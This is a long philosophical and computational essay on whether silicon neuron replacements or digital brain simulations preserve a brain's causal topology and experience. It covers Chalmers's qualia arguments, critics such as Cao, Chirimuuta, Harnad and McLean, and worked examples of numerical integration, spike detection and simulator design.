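A neuron receives signals from other neurons at thousands of junctions called synapses, many of them on its branching dendrites. If enough signals arrive close together, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along its axon. At the far ends of the axon, the spike usually releases a chemical transmitter onto other cells.

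Even in this simple picture, a list of incoming spikes may have to include where each one arrives, because the cell treats inputs at different places differently. Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024), in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, give the example of pyramidal cells in the cortex, whose lower dendrites handle signals from earlier stages of processing and whose upper dendrites handle feedback. They also cite evidence that one set of inputs to such a cell can determine what it transmits while another only amplifies the transmission. A chip that simply added up its inputs would not reproduce these differences.

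A neuron's outputs are also complex. Cao notes that a dendrite can produce local spikes that release transmitter nearby but rarely, if ever, affect the cell body or the axon. A chip could therefore match every spike in the axon and still fail to reproduce some of the neuron's effects on its neighbours. In such cases, the natural unit to replace may be a dendrite rather than a whole neuron.

Timing matters too, because the same response at the wrong speed may be different behaviour. A simulation of an entire brain could run at a hundredth of normal speed and keep all its events in order. A single chip running that slowly in a living brain would disrupt the order, because the neurons around it would still run at normal speed.

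These decisions lead to quite different specifications of the same neuron:

| Specification | Inputs and outputs | Internal state | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes only | Spikes arriving at the synapses and leaving along the axon | Whatever determines the next few spikes | Learning, release from dendrites, slow chemical effects |
| Spikes, slow chemical signals and plasticity | The same spikes, plus the concentrations of signalling chemicals | The strength of each synapse and slower conditions in the cell | Individual molecules |
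| Molecular state | Every molecule or charge that affects the cell or leaves it | The arrangement of the cell's molecules | Almost nothing |

Plasticity means lasting change in how a neuron responds, as in learning. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, A and B, each with a strength of 0.6, and fires when the strengths of its active inputs add up to at least 1. At first, it fires only when A and B are active together. Suppose also A's strength grows by 0.1 each time the neuron fires in this way. After four firings, A has a strength of 1.0 and can fire the neuron alone.

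A chip with both strengths fixed at 0.6 responds correctly to every combination of inputs at the start. It goes wrong only when A arrives alone after the fourth firing, so a short test would miss the error. Cao suggests counting a neuron's internal changes among its outputs because they alter how it will respond later. She allows that we might ignore plasticity if we only wanted to match a few hundred milliseconds of perception or action, although even then a cell may need to modify itself to adapt to its input.

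A chip that meets the second specification would store A's strength and change it by the neuron's own rule. The third specification requires much more detail, including which of the cell's ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through the membrane) are open at each moment. This could matter if the cell is so close to firing that a few channels determine whether it fires. Simulating this detail would also take an enormous amount of computation. Cao points out that simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes a great deal, and thinks some simulations might be impossible in the time and space available, even if they are possible in theory.

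Even the first specification involves some chemistry during the operation. Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026) emphasises in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* that a spike normally ends in the release of transmitter. A chip would therefore have to release and detect real transmitter as long as any of its neighbours were living neurons. Once surgeons had replaced a neighbour as well, the two chips could exchange electrical pulses instead, since causal topology leaves out how a connection works.

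*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* defines simulation and duplication relative to a chosen model. Under these definitions, a system simulates a neuron if the system's measurable properties map onto the model's mathematical states. To duplicate the neuron, it must also have the same kinds of measurable properties and work by the same causal processes. For example, a silicon circuit built in 1991 responds to an injected current with the same pattern of spikes as a cortical neuron, but whether it counts as a duplicate depends on whether the model includes only spikes and voltages or also the movement of ions. Sameness of causal topology falls somewhere between simulation and duplication, because it requires matching responses to interventions, which a mapping of states need not provide, but doesn't require matching materials.

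### How fine the grain must be

Chalmers requires a grain fine enough to determine how behaviour comes about. The fixed-strength chip fails this criterion because it leaves out learning, which affects behaviour. If single molecules made a difference of the right kind, we would have to use the third specification. Chalmers allows that the right description may be very fine-grained, and that brains may differ considerably from person to person at that grain. So his expectation that the level of neurons will be fine enough is a guess about which grain meets the criterion, and neuroscience could show that guess to be wrong without refuting the criterion.

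Brendan Ritchie, a commentator on Chalmers's paper, objects that the claim that causal topology suffices for a mind is then only trivially true. If Chalmers could answer every supposed counterexample by moving to a finer grain, his claim could never be false. It would eventually amount to the claim that anything just like a brain has a mind like the brain's.

The criterion seems to prevent this, because it mentions behaviour but not minds. Once a grain is fine enough to determine how a system produces its behaviour, Chalmers cannot choose a finer one. He must then accept that a silicon system with the same topology at that grain has experiences, which many people deny. The charge is more convincing for belief and learning, which he thinks are defined by their causal roles.

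But the claim would also have little content if nothing except a brain could have a brain's topology at the right grain. Cao argues for something close to this. Philosophers usually illustrate the idea that different materials can do the same job with things that have a single, clear purpose, such as mousetraps. Many devices can catch a mouse because the task requires little of them. The brain's parts do several jobs at once, and its metabolism evolved together with its signalling, so a substitute would have to satisfy many requirements together. She gives the example of a green brain. Colour plays no part in how the brain functions, but probably no set of materials would both look green and do everything the brain's own materials do. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green brain with exactly the same functions.

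Cao deliberately leaves experience out of the argument, and says her claims about replacement are compatible with Chalmers's view that the same organization guarantees the same experience. Both could be right if the same topology always comes with the same mind, but only something very like living tissue can have that topology. In that case, a silicon replacement could never be exact. Cao is less sceptical about copying narrow abilities, such as recognising objects under restricted conditions, which depend on fewer of the brain's properties.

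*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* quotes a 2024 book in which Chirimuuta holds that a perfect equivalent of a neuron "would have to be something more like a duplicate", well beyond Chalmers's electronic substitutes. In a later paper, she calls a system practically medium independent if a formal description of it can account for its behaviour and can feasibly be implemented in a fundamentally different material. She argues that the brain probably isn't such a system, because evolution had to limit energy use, and processes that exploit the special properties of their materials use less energy than processes that could run in any material. She cites a figure of about 17 watts for a human brain, compared with about 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, which is more than 100,000 times as much.

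Gualtiero Piccinini holds the opposite view, that spikes are medium independent and that artificial networks can perform computations similar enough to the brain's. Drayson argues that the importance of neural chemistry doesn't count against this, because a computation can be medium independent even if the way tissue performs it depends on physical details. Chirimuuta asks in reply why we should think the brain implements a formal system at all, since it evolved rather than being designed to do so, as computers were. A model that leaves out chemistry also doesn't show that the brain works without it.

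The question of causal topology depends on whether a description that leaves out the chemistry is still true of how the neurons affect one another. Evolution did not produce neurons in order to implement a formal system, but that doesn't matter here, since even a row of lamps could follow a rule by accident. The energy a chip uses doesn't settle the question either, because a chip that used 100,000 times as much energy as a neuron could still match it. High energy use does make a real replacement less likely, and if the replacement needed more energy than the universe could supply, it would be physically impossible as well as impractical.

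In *Is the mind a program?*, Euan McLean asks whether any description of the brain can leave out the chemistry. He examines the claim that a computer small enough to fit on the Earth's surface could simulate a brain at normal speed and have the same conscious experience. For this to be true, some description of the brain must be simple enough to run, contain everything about the experience and be causally closed. A description is causally closed if its earlier states are enough to predict its later ones, without the details it omits. Computers can be described this way because engineers keep software separate from hardware. McLean argues that there was no reason for natural selection to produce this separation, and that it works more like a hurried programmer who makes each new feature work by tangling it up with the old ones.

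The neuroscience in the argument comes largely from Cao. Spikes depend on other spikes, but also on glial cells, blood flow, temperature and much else. ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, also affects signalling in several ways. One could add ATP to the description, but its movement depends on other factors. McLean thinks we'd have to keep adding factors until the program became too large to run.

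When closure fails, a replacement chip can match a neuron's average response and still produce the wrong pattern of spikes. Suppose that a neuron responds to a certain input with a spike 90% of the time when its energy supply is high and 50% of the time when it is low, and that it spends half its time in each condition. Someone who recorded only the spikes would find an average of 70%, and might build a chip that fires with that probability each time. Chalmers's framework permits such a chip, because it allows probabilistic rules. But if the energy supply stays high or low for minutes at a time, the neuron will respond to all of ten inputs in quick succession about 17% of the time, while the chip will do so less than 3% of the time.

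Adding one component with the values "high" and "low" repairs this chip without tracking any molecules. So evidence that something affects spikes doesn't show that we need to simulate it in detail. One reader who commented on McLean's essay similarly said that a little extra code might replace whatever useful work ATP does, and that the brain may have enough redundancy to compute much the same things without it. Another noted that even a laptop isn't perfectly closed, because a wiring fault can change what it does. McLean agreed that closure comes in degrees, but answered that there are so many candidate mechanisms that at least one probably matters. That is a reasonable bet, but we still wouldn't know how much detail the mechanism would require.

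There is also reason to expect that a replacement need only match a neuron at a coarser level than its molecules. Cao quotes a 2018 review in which Chirimuuta observes that living systems keep functioning while their material is constantly disturbed, much as a tornado keeps its spiral shape. A neuron replaces its proteins as they wear out, and no two neurons have the same arrangement of molecules. If a person's behaviour depended on the exact arrangement, it would be hard to explain how memories could last even a week. Cao doubts that other materials could have the same stable patterns, and stability alone doesn't show that they could.

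Chalmers's appeal to noise also meets demands for exactness, because the result only has to be something the brain might have done if its background noise had been slightly different. This is enough to show that a simulation could have a mind of the same general kind, but less clearly enough for McLean's target, which is the very same experience that a particular brain has. Farisco and colleagues cite Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that functional similarity is a matter of degree, and the second specification could be very close without being perfect. The evidence counts strongly against the first specification but leaves the second open.

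### Fading and dancing qualia

Chalmers has two arguments about experience, and both start by assuming that the chips can do what the neurons did. They try to show that qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as how red looks to someone, could not change while the causal topology stayed the same.

Chalmers presented the fading qualia argument in a 1995 paper, *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He considers a person looking at something bright red while their neurons are replaced one at a time, and supposes that the all-silicon version of this person would feel nothing. The experience must then disappear at some point during the replacement. If it disappears all at once, replacing a single neuron takes the person from vivid red to no experience, which would be a strangely abrupt law of nature. If it fades, at some stage the person has only a dim pink experience. But the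 causal topology hasn't changed, so the person still says, and in every way that affects behaviour still believes, that the red is bright. This person would be attentive and rational but mistaken about nearly everything they are experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that the experience never fades.

People who lose their sight through brain damage sometimes insist that they can see, so large mistakes about one's own experience may be possible. But the damage has changed how these patients' brains work, which helps to explain their mistake, whereas in the fading case the brain still works the same way at the chosen grain.

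The dancing qualia argument also covers someone who thinks that a silicon brain would have experiences, but different ones. Chalmers proceeds as follows:

1. Suppose that two systems have the same causal topology but different experiences, because one is made of neurons and the other of silicon.
2. Turn the first into the second by gradual replacement. Somewhere along the way there must be two systems, N and S, that differ in less than a tenth of their parts and still have different experiences.
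3. In N, install a silicon backup next to the neural circuit that S lacks, with the same topology as that circuit, and add a switch between the two.
4. Flip the switch. N becomes a version of S, so the experience changes, perhaps from bright red to bright blue.
5. The topology is the same as before, so the person behaves in the same way and has no thought along the lines of "something strange just happened" that could affect anything else.
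6. Flip the switch back and forth. Red and blue alternate in the person's experience, and the person never notices.

Chalmers thinks the last step of the argument is absurd, because someone whose experience changes could notice the change, and noticing it would make some causal difference. He therefore rejects the supposition it started from. The limit of a tenth keeps the changes large. If we went from red to blue in billions of tiny steps, each might be too small to notice, but with eleven steps at least one must be substantial.

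The argument works only if the chip matches the neuron in every respect that affects whether the patient notices a change. If the chips' connection strengths were fixed, the patient would stop learning properly and other people would soon find out, so the switch would have changed the topology. If Cao is right that only something like living tissue could match a neuron well enough, no silicon backup would make the experiment work. Chalmers could apply the argument to other differences between systems, but that would not show anything about silicon.

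### Harnad's objection

Harnad argues that the patient fails to notice the change only because Chalmers has required it. The two circuits must produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so a patient who has stopped feeling anything must still say "I am feeling", even though this is no longer true. Since this requirement fixes the patient's words whatever happens to the experience, those words are not evidence of whether the experience has changed.

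Harnad compares feeling with movement. If we switched from real planets to a computer model with the same abstract organization, we would see the movement stop. Feeling may also be a dynamical property, one that depends on particular physical processes, but only the person who has it can observe it. Harnad says only that Chalmers can't rule out this possibility by assuming identical behaviour. He doesn't insist that the processes be biological or claim that a person without feelings could really behave exactly like us. Chalmers calls noticing that has no effects a "thin" event. Harnad replies that the difference could be as great as that between day and night.

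Harnad is right that the patient's report is worthless as evidence. A surgeon who flipped the switch on a real patient and heard "no change" would learn only that the backup worked. But Chalmers can rely instead on the principle that a person could notice a change in their experience, and that noticing it would have some effect on what they go on to think or do. Harnad's objection makes clear that the thought experiment does not prove this principle, so one still has to decide whether to believe it.

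Rejecting it is easier if the switch turns off all feeling, because nobody is left to notice, so the lack of a reaction isn't odd. When red changes to blue, though, the person is still conscious. Harnad says that the person having the experience could detect the change, but nobody else could. But detecting it could leave no memory and could not influence the person's next thought, because both depend on the topology. A moment later, the person would be certain that nothing had happened. It is hard to say what such detection would be, and Harnad has to separate experience from nearly everything we ordinarily call being aware of it.

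The dancing qualia argument gives some support to Chalmers's view but doesn't prove it. He claims only that topology suffices for experience given the laws of nature, so it would be enough for him if dancing qualia were very unlikely. They seem unlikely, but we judge this from people made of neurons, in whom experience and judgement usually match. Harnad and Chalmers disagree about whether the two would also match in silicon.

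### From chips to a program

Harnad contrasts an artificial heart, which pumps blood, with a simulated heart, which pumps nothing. A chip that replaces a neuron is more like the artificial heart, since it exchanges real signals with its neighbours. Harnad leaves open whether synthetic devices could feel, so he could accept that a brain made of chips has experiences if the chips have the right dynamics. However, he describes the end of Chalmers's series as a computer that software has given the causal powers of a brain, which is a different machine from a brain made of chips.

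The thought experiment stipulates that the brain made of chips has a separate, lasting part for every neuron and a link for every connection. A computer running a simulation may have only stored numbers and a processor that updates them. Chalmers connects the two cases by having one worker take over the jobs of two neighbours, and repeating this until a single worker does everything. These mergers reduce the number of working parts, so they aren't covered by the argument that the table stays the same through 86 billion one-to-one replacements. That argument shows that changing the material can preserve the causal topology, provided that the new parts follow the old rules at the chosen grain. It can't show that a program preserves the topology, because it assumes that the parts and their connections are there.

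## One neuron's voltage computed in time steps

A program updates its value for a neuron's voltage only at intervals, whereas the real voltage changes continuously. The program's dependencies could therefore differ from the neuron's even when it simulates only one neuron.

The simplest model in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Let v be the voltage across the membrane, measured from its resting value. Inputs push v up or down, while charge leaks through the membrane and brings v back towards 0:

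τ dv/dt = −v + RI

Here I is the input current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ is a time constant that sets how fast the charge leaks. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and v drops to a reset value. *Linear Response of General Observables in Spiking Neuronal Network Models* uses a version in which v then stays at the reset value for a short refractory period.

The Hodgkin–Huxley model, published in 1952 after experiments on the squid giant axon, also explains how a spike happens. It adds three variables for the gates on the membrane's sodium and potassium channels. The voltage opens and closes the gates, the currents through the channels change the voltage, and this feedback produces a spike without a rule for when to fire. A program has to update four numbers instead of one, but the same problems arise, and they are easier to see in the leaky model.

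### Replacing a curve with steps

Suppose that v is 10 mV, τ is 10 ms and there is no input. The equation then has an exact solution, v = 10e^(−t/10), which gives 3.68 mV after 10 ms. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations have no such formula, so programs approximate them. The simplest way is Euler's method, which works out how fast v is changing now and assumes that it will go on changing at that rate for a whole step of length h:

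next v = v − (h/τ)v = (1 − h/τ)v

The program multiplies v by 0.9 at every 1 ms step. The first step takes v from 10 to 9 mV, but the true value is 9.05 mV, because the leak slows as the voltage falls and Euler's method uses the starting rate for the whole step. After ten steps, the computed voltage is 3.49 mV.

| Step | Factor per step | v after 10 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | | 3.68 mV |
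| 0.1 ms | 0.99 | 3.66 mV |
| 1 ms | 0.9 | 3.49 mV |
| 5 ms | 0.5 | 2.50 mV |
| 10 ms | 0 | 0 mV |

A step of 25 ms makes the factor −1.5, so v goes from 10 to −15, then to 22.5 and −33.75. Any step longer than 20 ms makes v alternate in sign and grow in magnitude. *Thermodynamic Formalism in Neuronal Dynamics and Spike Train Statistics*, which uses the same factor, therefore requires a step much shorter than τ.

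Shorter steps take more computing. *NESTML*, a paper on a language for describing neuron models, treats the choice of step as a trade-off between the amount of computing and the precision and stability of the result. Modellers often check their choice by repeating the simulation with a shorter step. *Dynamical modeling of multi-scale variability in neuronal competition*, for example, used a step of 0.1 and confirmed that the network behaved consistently when the step was shortened to 0.01.

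These errors come from Euler's method, not from the use of time steps. If the program instead multiplied v by e^(−h/τ) at each step, or about 0.905 for a 1 ms step, the computed voltage would match the true curve at every step. But this works only when the equation has an exact solution between spikes.

### What an error does to a spike

In this model, neurons affect one another only through spikes, so an error in v affects the rest of the network only if it changes a spike. Let the threshold be 15 mV above rest. A steady current that would eventually bring v to 20 mV makes the neuron fire after 13.86 ms, and a program with 1 ms Euler steps records the spike at 14 ms. The program's spike is 0.14 ms late, but it still depends on the current as the neuron's spike does, since a stronger current would make both occur earlier.

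The same small error can remove a spike. Suppose v starts at 10 mV again, and 10 ms later a volley of inputs adds 11.4 mV. The real total is 15.08 mV, so the neuron fires. The program with 1 ms steps computes 14.89 mV and produces no spike, while steps of 0.1 ms give 15.06 mV and a spike. The neuron and the 1 ms program differ only for volleys between roughly 11.3 and 11.5 mV, so a few random interventions would probably miss the error.

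Even a program that computes v exactly can miss a spike if it checks the threshold only at the end of each step. If v is 14.5 mV at the start of a 1 ms step and an input adds 1 mV after 0.2 ms, v rises to 15.2 mV and leaks back to 14.0 mV before the check. Krishnan, Porta Mana and colleagues (2018), in *Perfect Detection of Spikes in the Linear Sub-threshold Dynamics of Point Neurons*, solved this problem for models with simple enough equations. Their method checks whether the neuron starts the step in a state that leads to a crossing at any time during it. They also confirmed that the ordinary check misses fewer than one spike in 10^8 under biologically relevant conditions. Even at that low rate, a simulation of a brain with 86 billion neurons, each firing once a second, could miss up to 860 spikes a second.

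The more serious errors give the program a dependence that the neuron lacks. Suppose an inhibitory input pushes v to 10 mV below rest. The leak should bring v back up towards 0. With a step of 25 ms, the program multiplies −10 by −1.5, gets 15 mV and records a spike, so inhibition makes the simulated neuron fire. Nobody would deliberately choose such a long step for a neuron with this time constant, but someone could choose it by accident for a model with both slow and fast processes.

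A sensible step can also do this, though less obviously. If two neurons reach threshold at 13.2 and 13.8 ms, a program with 1 ms steps records both spikes at 14 ms. Krishnan and colleagues call this artificial synchronization. Suppose each spike adds 7.6 mV to a third neuron. In the real network, the first input has leaked to 7.2 mV by the time the second arrives, so the total is 14.8 mV and the third neuron doesn't fire. The program adds both inputs at once, gets 15.2 mV and makes it fire. The simulated neuron also can't respond to changes in the gap between the two spikes, as the real one would, if both spikes stay within the same step.

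Programs can avoid this by jumping from one spike to the next instead of using fixed steps, or by keeping the steps and also storing the exact time of each spike. Stepping can alter the causal topology of even a very small network, but how much depends on the method, and programmers can usually make the change as small as they like (leaving aside the order in which a program updates its neurons).

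### Random numbers from a shared source

When a spike arrives at a real synapse, the synapse may or may not release transmitter, depending on the random motion of a small number of molecules. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) cites a release probability of about 50% for synapses between certain large cortical cells in slices of brain tissue, and an estimate of about 10% for the same synapses in a living animal.

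A program usually imitates this with a pseudo-random generator, a rule that turns one stored number into the next so that the sequence looks random. The starting number, or seed, determines the whole sequence. To give transmitter release a 10% chance, the program scales the next number to between 0 and 1 and simulates a release if the result is below 0.1.

Suppose all the synapses in a simulation share one random number generator, and its next two numbers are 0.62 and 0.04. Neurons A and B have no connection, direct or indirect. A fires, and its synapse draws 0.62 and fails. Then B fires, and its synapse draws 0.04 and releases transmitter. If we rerun the simulation from the same point but stop A from firing, B's synapse draws 0.62 and fails. The outcome at B's synapse therefore depends on A, as does the outcome at every synapse that draws a number later.

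Someone who only watched the simulation would not notice the fault, because every synapse would still succeed about 10% of the time with no visible link to the others. It appears when we intervene on A and hold the generator's starting number fixed. The simulation violates even the weaker of Lorenz and Tull's two conditions, because A affects B by a route that the network lacks. A programmer could remove this route by drawing a number for every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived. But the generator would still be a common cause of all the releases, and changing its stored number would change releases throughout the network. Lorenz and Tull's stricter condition rules out hidden mechanisms of this kind.

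Heat, like the random number generator, is outside the map and affects every synapse in the brain. But the molecular motion it causes at one synapse is practically independent of the motion at another, whereas a single generator for the whole network draws the noise for every synapse from one sequence.

Giving each synapse its own generator and seed solves most of the problem, but Nolte and colleagues point out a smaller one that remains in their own model. With a fixed seed, an extra spike advances the sequence of random numbers, which can change whether the synapse responds to the next spike. To address this, they repeated the relevant simulations with a non-random version of the synapse and found qualitatively similar results. A computer could also take its random numbers from physical noise in a circuit. The shared generator is therefore a fault in some simulations, but it doesn't show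 that every simulation must fail. The fault would go unnoticed in a simulation whose activity looked perfectly realistic.

### How far one spike spreads

If a network damped small disturbances, a missing or misplaced spike would soon stop affecting its activity. London, Roth and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, using the barrel cortex of anaesthetised rats, a region that processes signals from the whiskers.

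London and colleagues recorded from 40 neurons and injected tiny pulses of current, about as brief as those that arrive at a synapse, to measure how much each pulse changed the chance of a spike in the next 5 ms. In one cell, a pulse of 25 picoamperes raised that chance by 0.004. From the slope of this relationship across all 40 cells and the average strength of a real connection, they calculated that one extra input spike produces an extra output spike with a probability of 0.019. A neuron in this region connects to about 1,500 others, so one added spike should cause about 28 more (28 ± 13). This figure comes from multiplying the measured sensitivity by published values for the strength and number of connections, not from counting spikes.

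If every added spike caused 28 others, there would be 17 million after five rounds. This doesn't happen, because extra spikes in inhibitory neurons cancel some of the effect, and the network settles into a state in which extra and missing spikes are equally common. London and colleagues looked for the effect directly by triggering single spikes in one neuron and recording its neighbours with a 16-site electrode. Over ten experiments, the neighbours' firing rate rose by 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second during the first 10 to 20 ms, compared with the 0.04 to 0.08 predicted from the earlier results. This agreement is the best reason to take the figure of 28 seriously, although the experiments tested the calculation only indirectly, and anaesthesia may have affected some of the results.

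The spread may also depend on which cells receive the spike. Neuroscience News' *Keeping the Excitement Under Control* describes recordings in which single inputs in the upper layers of cortex had little effect on the firing of excitatory neurons but caused precisely timed spikes in one class of inhibitory neuron. One spike would still alter the network there, mainly by inhibiting other cells.

Nolte and colleagues followed the whole process in a simulation of 31,346 neurons from rat cortex, with about 36 million synapses. They restarted the simulation twice from the same saved state, with different random seeds. Within 20 ms, the difference between the two runs' voltages had passed half of its final size. When they used the same random numbers in both runs but added one spike to one neuron, the runs still diverged, though more slowly. Even a pulse of current that moved most spikes by less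 than 0.05 ms eventually had much the same effect. The 1 ms Euler steps above moved a spike by 0.14 ms. A simulation with errors of that size would therefore soon diverge from the brain it models, even if it started in exactly the same state.

The intervention test therefore has to compare the brain and its simulation over a few milliseconds, or compare the probabilities of different outcomes over many runs. If we set one neuron's voltage in both and compare the exact spikes a second later, they won't match, but two runs of the same brain wouldn't match either.

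### Whether the lost precision matters

Chalmers also applies his argument about noise to chaos, which could turn a microscopic rounding error into a large difference. He argues that a mind's proper working can't plausibly depend on the tenth decimal place of a voltage, because noise would obscure such small differences. As with the silicon chips, the simulation only has to do something the brain might have done.

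"Wash out" is a slightly misleading phrase, since the experiments suggest that tiny differences grow. But this mostly helps Chalmers, because the brain's own noise keeps sending it down new paths, and a brain that needed one exact path could not work. London and colleagues estimate that the spread of extra and missing spikes makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 mV from one occasion to another. The error after 10 ms of 1 ms Euler steps was 0.19 mV. London and colleagues conclude that the cortex probably carries information in the average firing rates of large groups of neurons, which can survive changes to individual spikes. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a model network in which weak noise noticeably shifted the spikes but left the accuracy of the network's answers almost unchanged.

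Irregular spikes alone would be poor evidence of noise, because the output neurons in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* follow a fixed rule and their spikes still look random. Chalmers can rely more safely on synapses, where thermal motion makes neurotransmitter release unpredictable. He also doesn't need the whole brain to be equally noisy. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) found in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* that when mice touched objects with their whiskers, the responses of layer 4 neurons varied less than random firing would, often reaching the theoretical minimum. More than 70% of these neurons' spikes came in millisecond-scale periods after a touch. A simulation of these cells may need steps well below 1 ms, but it doesn't need precision to ten decimal places.

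The reply works less well for errors that always go in the same direction. Noise sometimes raises a voltage and sometimes lowers it, but Euler's method with 1 ms steps makes every neuron leak too fast. At each tick, the program gives exactly the values of a neuron with a time constant of 9.5 ms instead of 10 ms. A brain whose neurons all leaked 5% faster would be a slightly different brain, rather than the same brain with more noise. Steps of 0.1 ms reduce the discrepancy to about 0.5%, so the error is a reason to use short steps rather than an objection to simulation.

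A bigger gap in the reply is that it covers what the simulation does but not what it would have done. A program that uses one random number generator for all its synapses can produce a run that the brain might well have produced. But Chalmers's own theory of implementation requires the right counterfactuals, and in this program a synapse would have behaved differently if a neuron unconnected to it had stayed silent. Whether the brain might have done the same is a good standard for judging a run, but to preserve the causal topology, the program must also respond to interventions as the brain might have.

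None of this addresses the view that continuous change matters in itself. Someone with this view can agree that noise prevents a neuron from relying on the difference between 3.68 mV and 3.6800000001 mV. The neuron's voltage still changes continuously, while the number stored in the program stays the same between updates. Kanai and Ma include "temporally continuous self-conditioning" in a list of structures that a theory of consciousness might require, which presumably means that a system's state shapes its own next state without a break.

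Chalmers shows that his framework could accommodate this view by letting the components of a CSA take real numbers as values and replacing the step-by-step rules with differential equations. Each continuous quantity would then have to correspond to a continuous physical quantity in the machine, and a number stored in a digital computer does not. By that standard, a numerical simulation lacks the neuron's causal topology however short its steps are. Chalmers answers that noise prevents any physical system from implementing a continuous computation exactly, and that a discrete system can approximate one equally well. He is right about the values, but the continuity theorist requires smooth change, which accurate values don't provide.

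Chalmers answers this better with his rule that the right grain is one fine enough to determine behaviour. If nothing a person does depends on what happens within a hundredth of a millisecond, a program with steps of that length has the topology that matters. The continuity theorist then has to say, as Harnad did about the silicon backup, that experience depends on something that makes no difference to what anyone says or notices.

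A theorist who uses continuity to exclude the computer must also say which quantities have to be continuous. A neuron's voltage comes from individual charged atoms, and each channel in its membrane is either open or shut, so the smooth curve in the equations is partly an average. The computer's circuits have voltages that vary smoothly as they switch, so the computer would meet a general requirement of continuity. To exclude it, the theorist has to require that whatever stands for the neuron's voltage rise smoothly when that voltage does. A binary number does not meet this requirement. When a stored value goes from 7 to 8, the smallest possible increase, its last four bits all flip at once, from 0111 to 1000.

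## A whole network run by one processor

Even if a stored number can represent one neuron's voltage, the numbers in a simulated network also have to affect one another as the neurons do. A brain made of silicon chips would have a separate working part for each neuron. An ordinary stored-program computer keeps instructions and data in memory and carries out the instructions with a shared processor. If one processor simulates a million neurons, it spends about a millionth of its time on each.

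### One step of the simulator

NEST is an open-source program for simulating networks of spiking neurons. *Closed-loop coupling of both physiological spindle model and spinal pathways* describes a connection in NEST as consisting of a sending neuron, a receiving neuron, a weight and a delay. The weight sets how strongly a spike affects the receiver, and the delay sets how long the spike takes to arrive.

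Suppose neuron A is a leaky neuron with a time constant of 10 ms and a threshold of 15 mV. Its voltage is now 14.9 mV, and it has a connection to neuron B with a weight of 0.5 mV and a delay of 1.5 ms. With steps of 0.1 ms, a simulator of this kind does roughly the following:

1. The processor fetches A's voltage from memory, along with the total input due to reach A in this step, say 0.3 mV.
2. It multiplies 14.9 by 0.990 to account for the leak and adds the input, which gives 15.05 mV.
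3. This is above the threshold, so A fires, and the processor writes A's reset value, 0, back to memory.
4. The processor looks up A's connections, finds B, and adds 0.5 to B's list of future inputs, in the entry for 15 steps later.
5. It goes on to the next neuron.

Fifteen steps later, the processor fetches that entry and raises B's voltage. If A had started at 14.7 mV, the total would have been only 14.85 mV and B would have received nothing from A. So B's voltage depends on A's, as it should.

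The list must also represent spikes in transit. If neuron C sends B a spike worth 0.3 mV due in the same step, the entry becomes 0.8, and setting it to 0 stops both spikes, whereas cutting A's axon in a brain would stop only A's spike. The version of NEST in *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex*, which runs on graphics processors, keeps each neuron's spikes in that neuron's own queue. A counter for each spike goes up by one at every step, and the program delivers the spike when the counter matches a connection's delay. With this design, we can delete A's spike without deleting C's. Two programs that compute identical voltages can therefore differ in which interventions they allow on a spike in transit.

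NEST also doesn't have to finish one step for the whole network before starting the next. *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* describes a cycle in which the program updates the neurons, exchanges their spikes and then delivers them. Each cycle lasts as long as the shortest delay in the network, which was one step of 0.1 ms in two of the paper's networks and 15 steps in a third. Within a cycle, the program takes each neuron through all its steps without interruption. This is safe because no spike can affect another neuron's voltage until the shortest delay has passed, as *Event-Based Update of Synapses in Voltage-Based Learning Rules* explains.

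In a network with a 15-step cycle, the program may therefore take A to 1.5 ms while B is still at 0. The memory then never contains the voltages of all the neurons at 0.7 ms. A state map that reads every neuron at the same moment can find the network's state only at the ends of cycles. A map could instead read each neuron when the processor reaches 0.7 ms for that neuron, and interventions timed this way would still have the right effects. But the map would be combining states that never existed at the same time.

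### Silent neurons and moving numbers

Programs save time by postponing updates that nothing depends on yet. NEST updates neurons at regular intervals but updates a synapse only when the sending neuron fires, according to *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience*. Suppose activity in the receiving neuron should strengthen a synapse from 0.6 to 0.7 while the sending neuron is silent. The stored strength can stay at 0.6 until the sender's next spike, when the program calculates the change from a record of the receiver's activity. The delay is harmless because a synapse's strength affects the receiver only when a spike arrives.

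A fully event-driven program treats neurons in the same way. It might store A's voltage as 10 mV, together with the time of the last update, 0 ms. If the next input arrives at 10 ms, the program calculates that the voltage has leaked to 3.68 mV and adds the input. At 5 ms, the modelled voltage is 6.07 mV, but the memory still contains 10. The state map must therefore combine the stored voltage, the stored time and the program's clock. This rule is still simple, we can fix it in advance, and interventions work if we follow it. To set A to 6 mV at 5 ms, we have to change the stored voltage to 6 and the stored time to 5.

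A real neuron keeps leaking while it is silent, but an event-driven program leaves the number representing it unchanged. This could matter to Kanai and Ma, who say that a part's counterfactuals count only if the part is active. A program with 0.1 ms steps rewrites a silent neuron's voltage 10,000 times a second, while an event-driven program may not update it at all in that time. On their requirement, the first program could seemingly realize the network and the second could fail to, even if both produced exactly the same spikes, and it would be strange for experience to depend on that difference.

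The numbers also move between main memory and a cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor's circuits that holds copies of the numbers it is using. Traffic between the processor and main memory can limit the speed of a simulation, and *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (Pronold, Jordan and colleagues, 2021) covers how to use caches efficiently in code for spiking networks. When A fires, the processor may write A's new voltage, 0, to the cache while main memory still contains 14.9. Changing the number in main memory at that point would not affect A, because the processor would use the copy in the cache and later overwrite the change.

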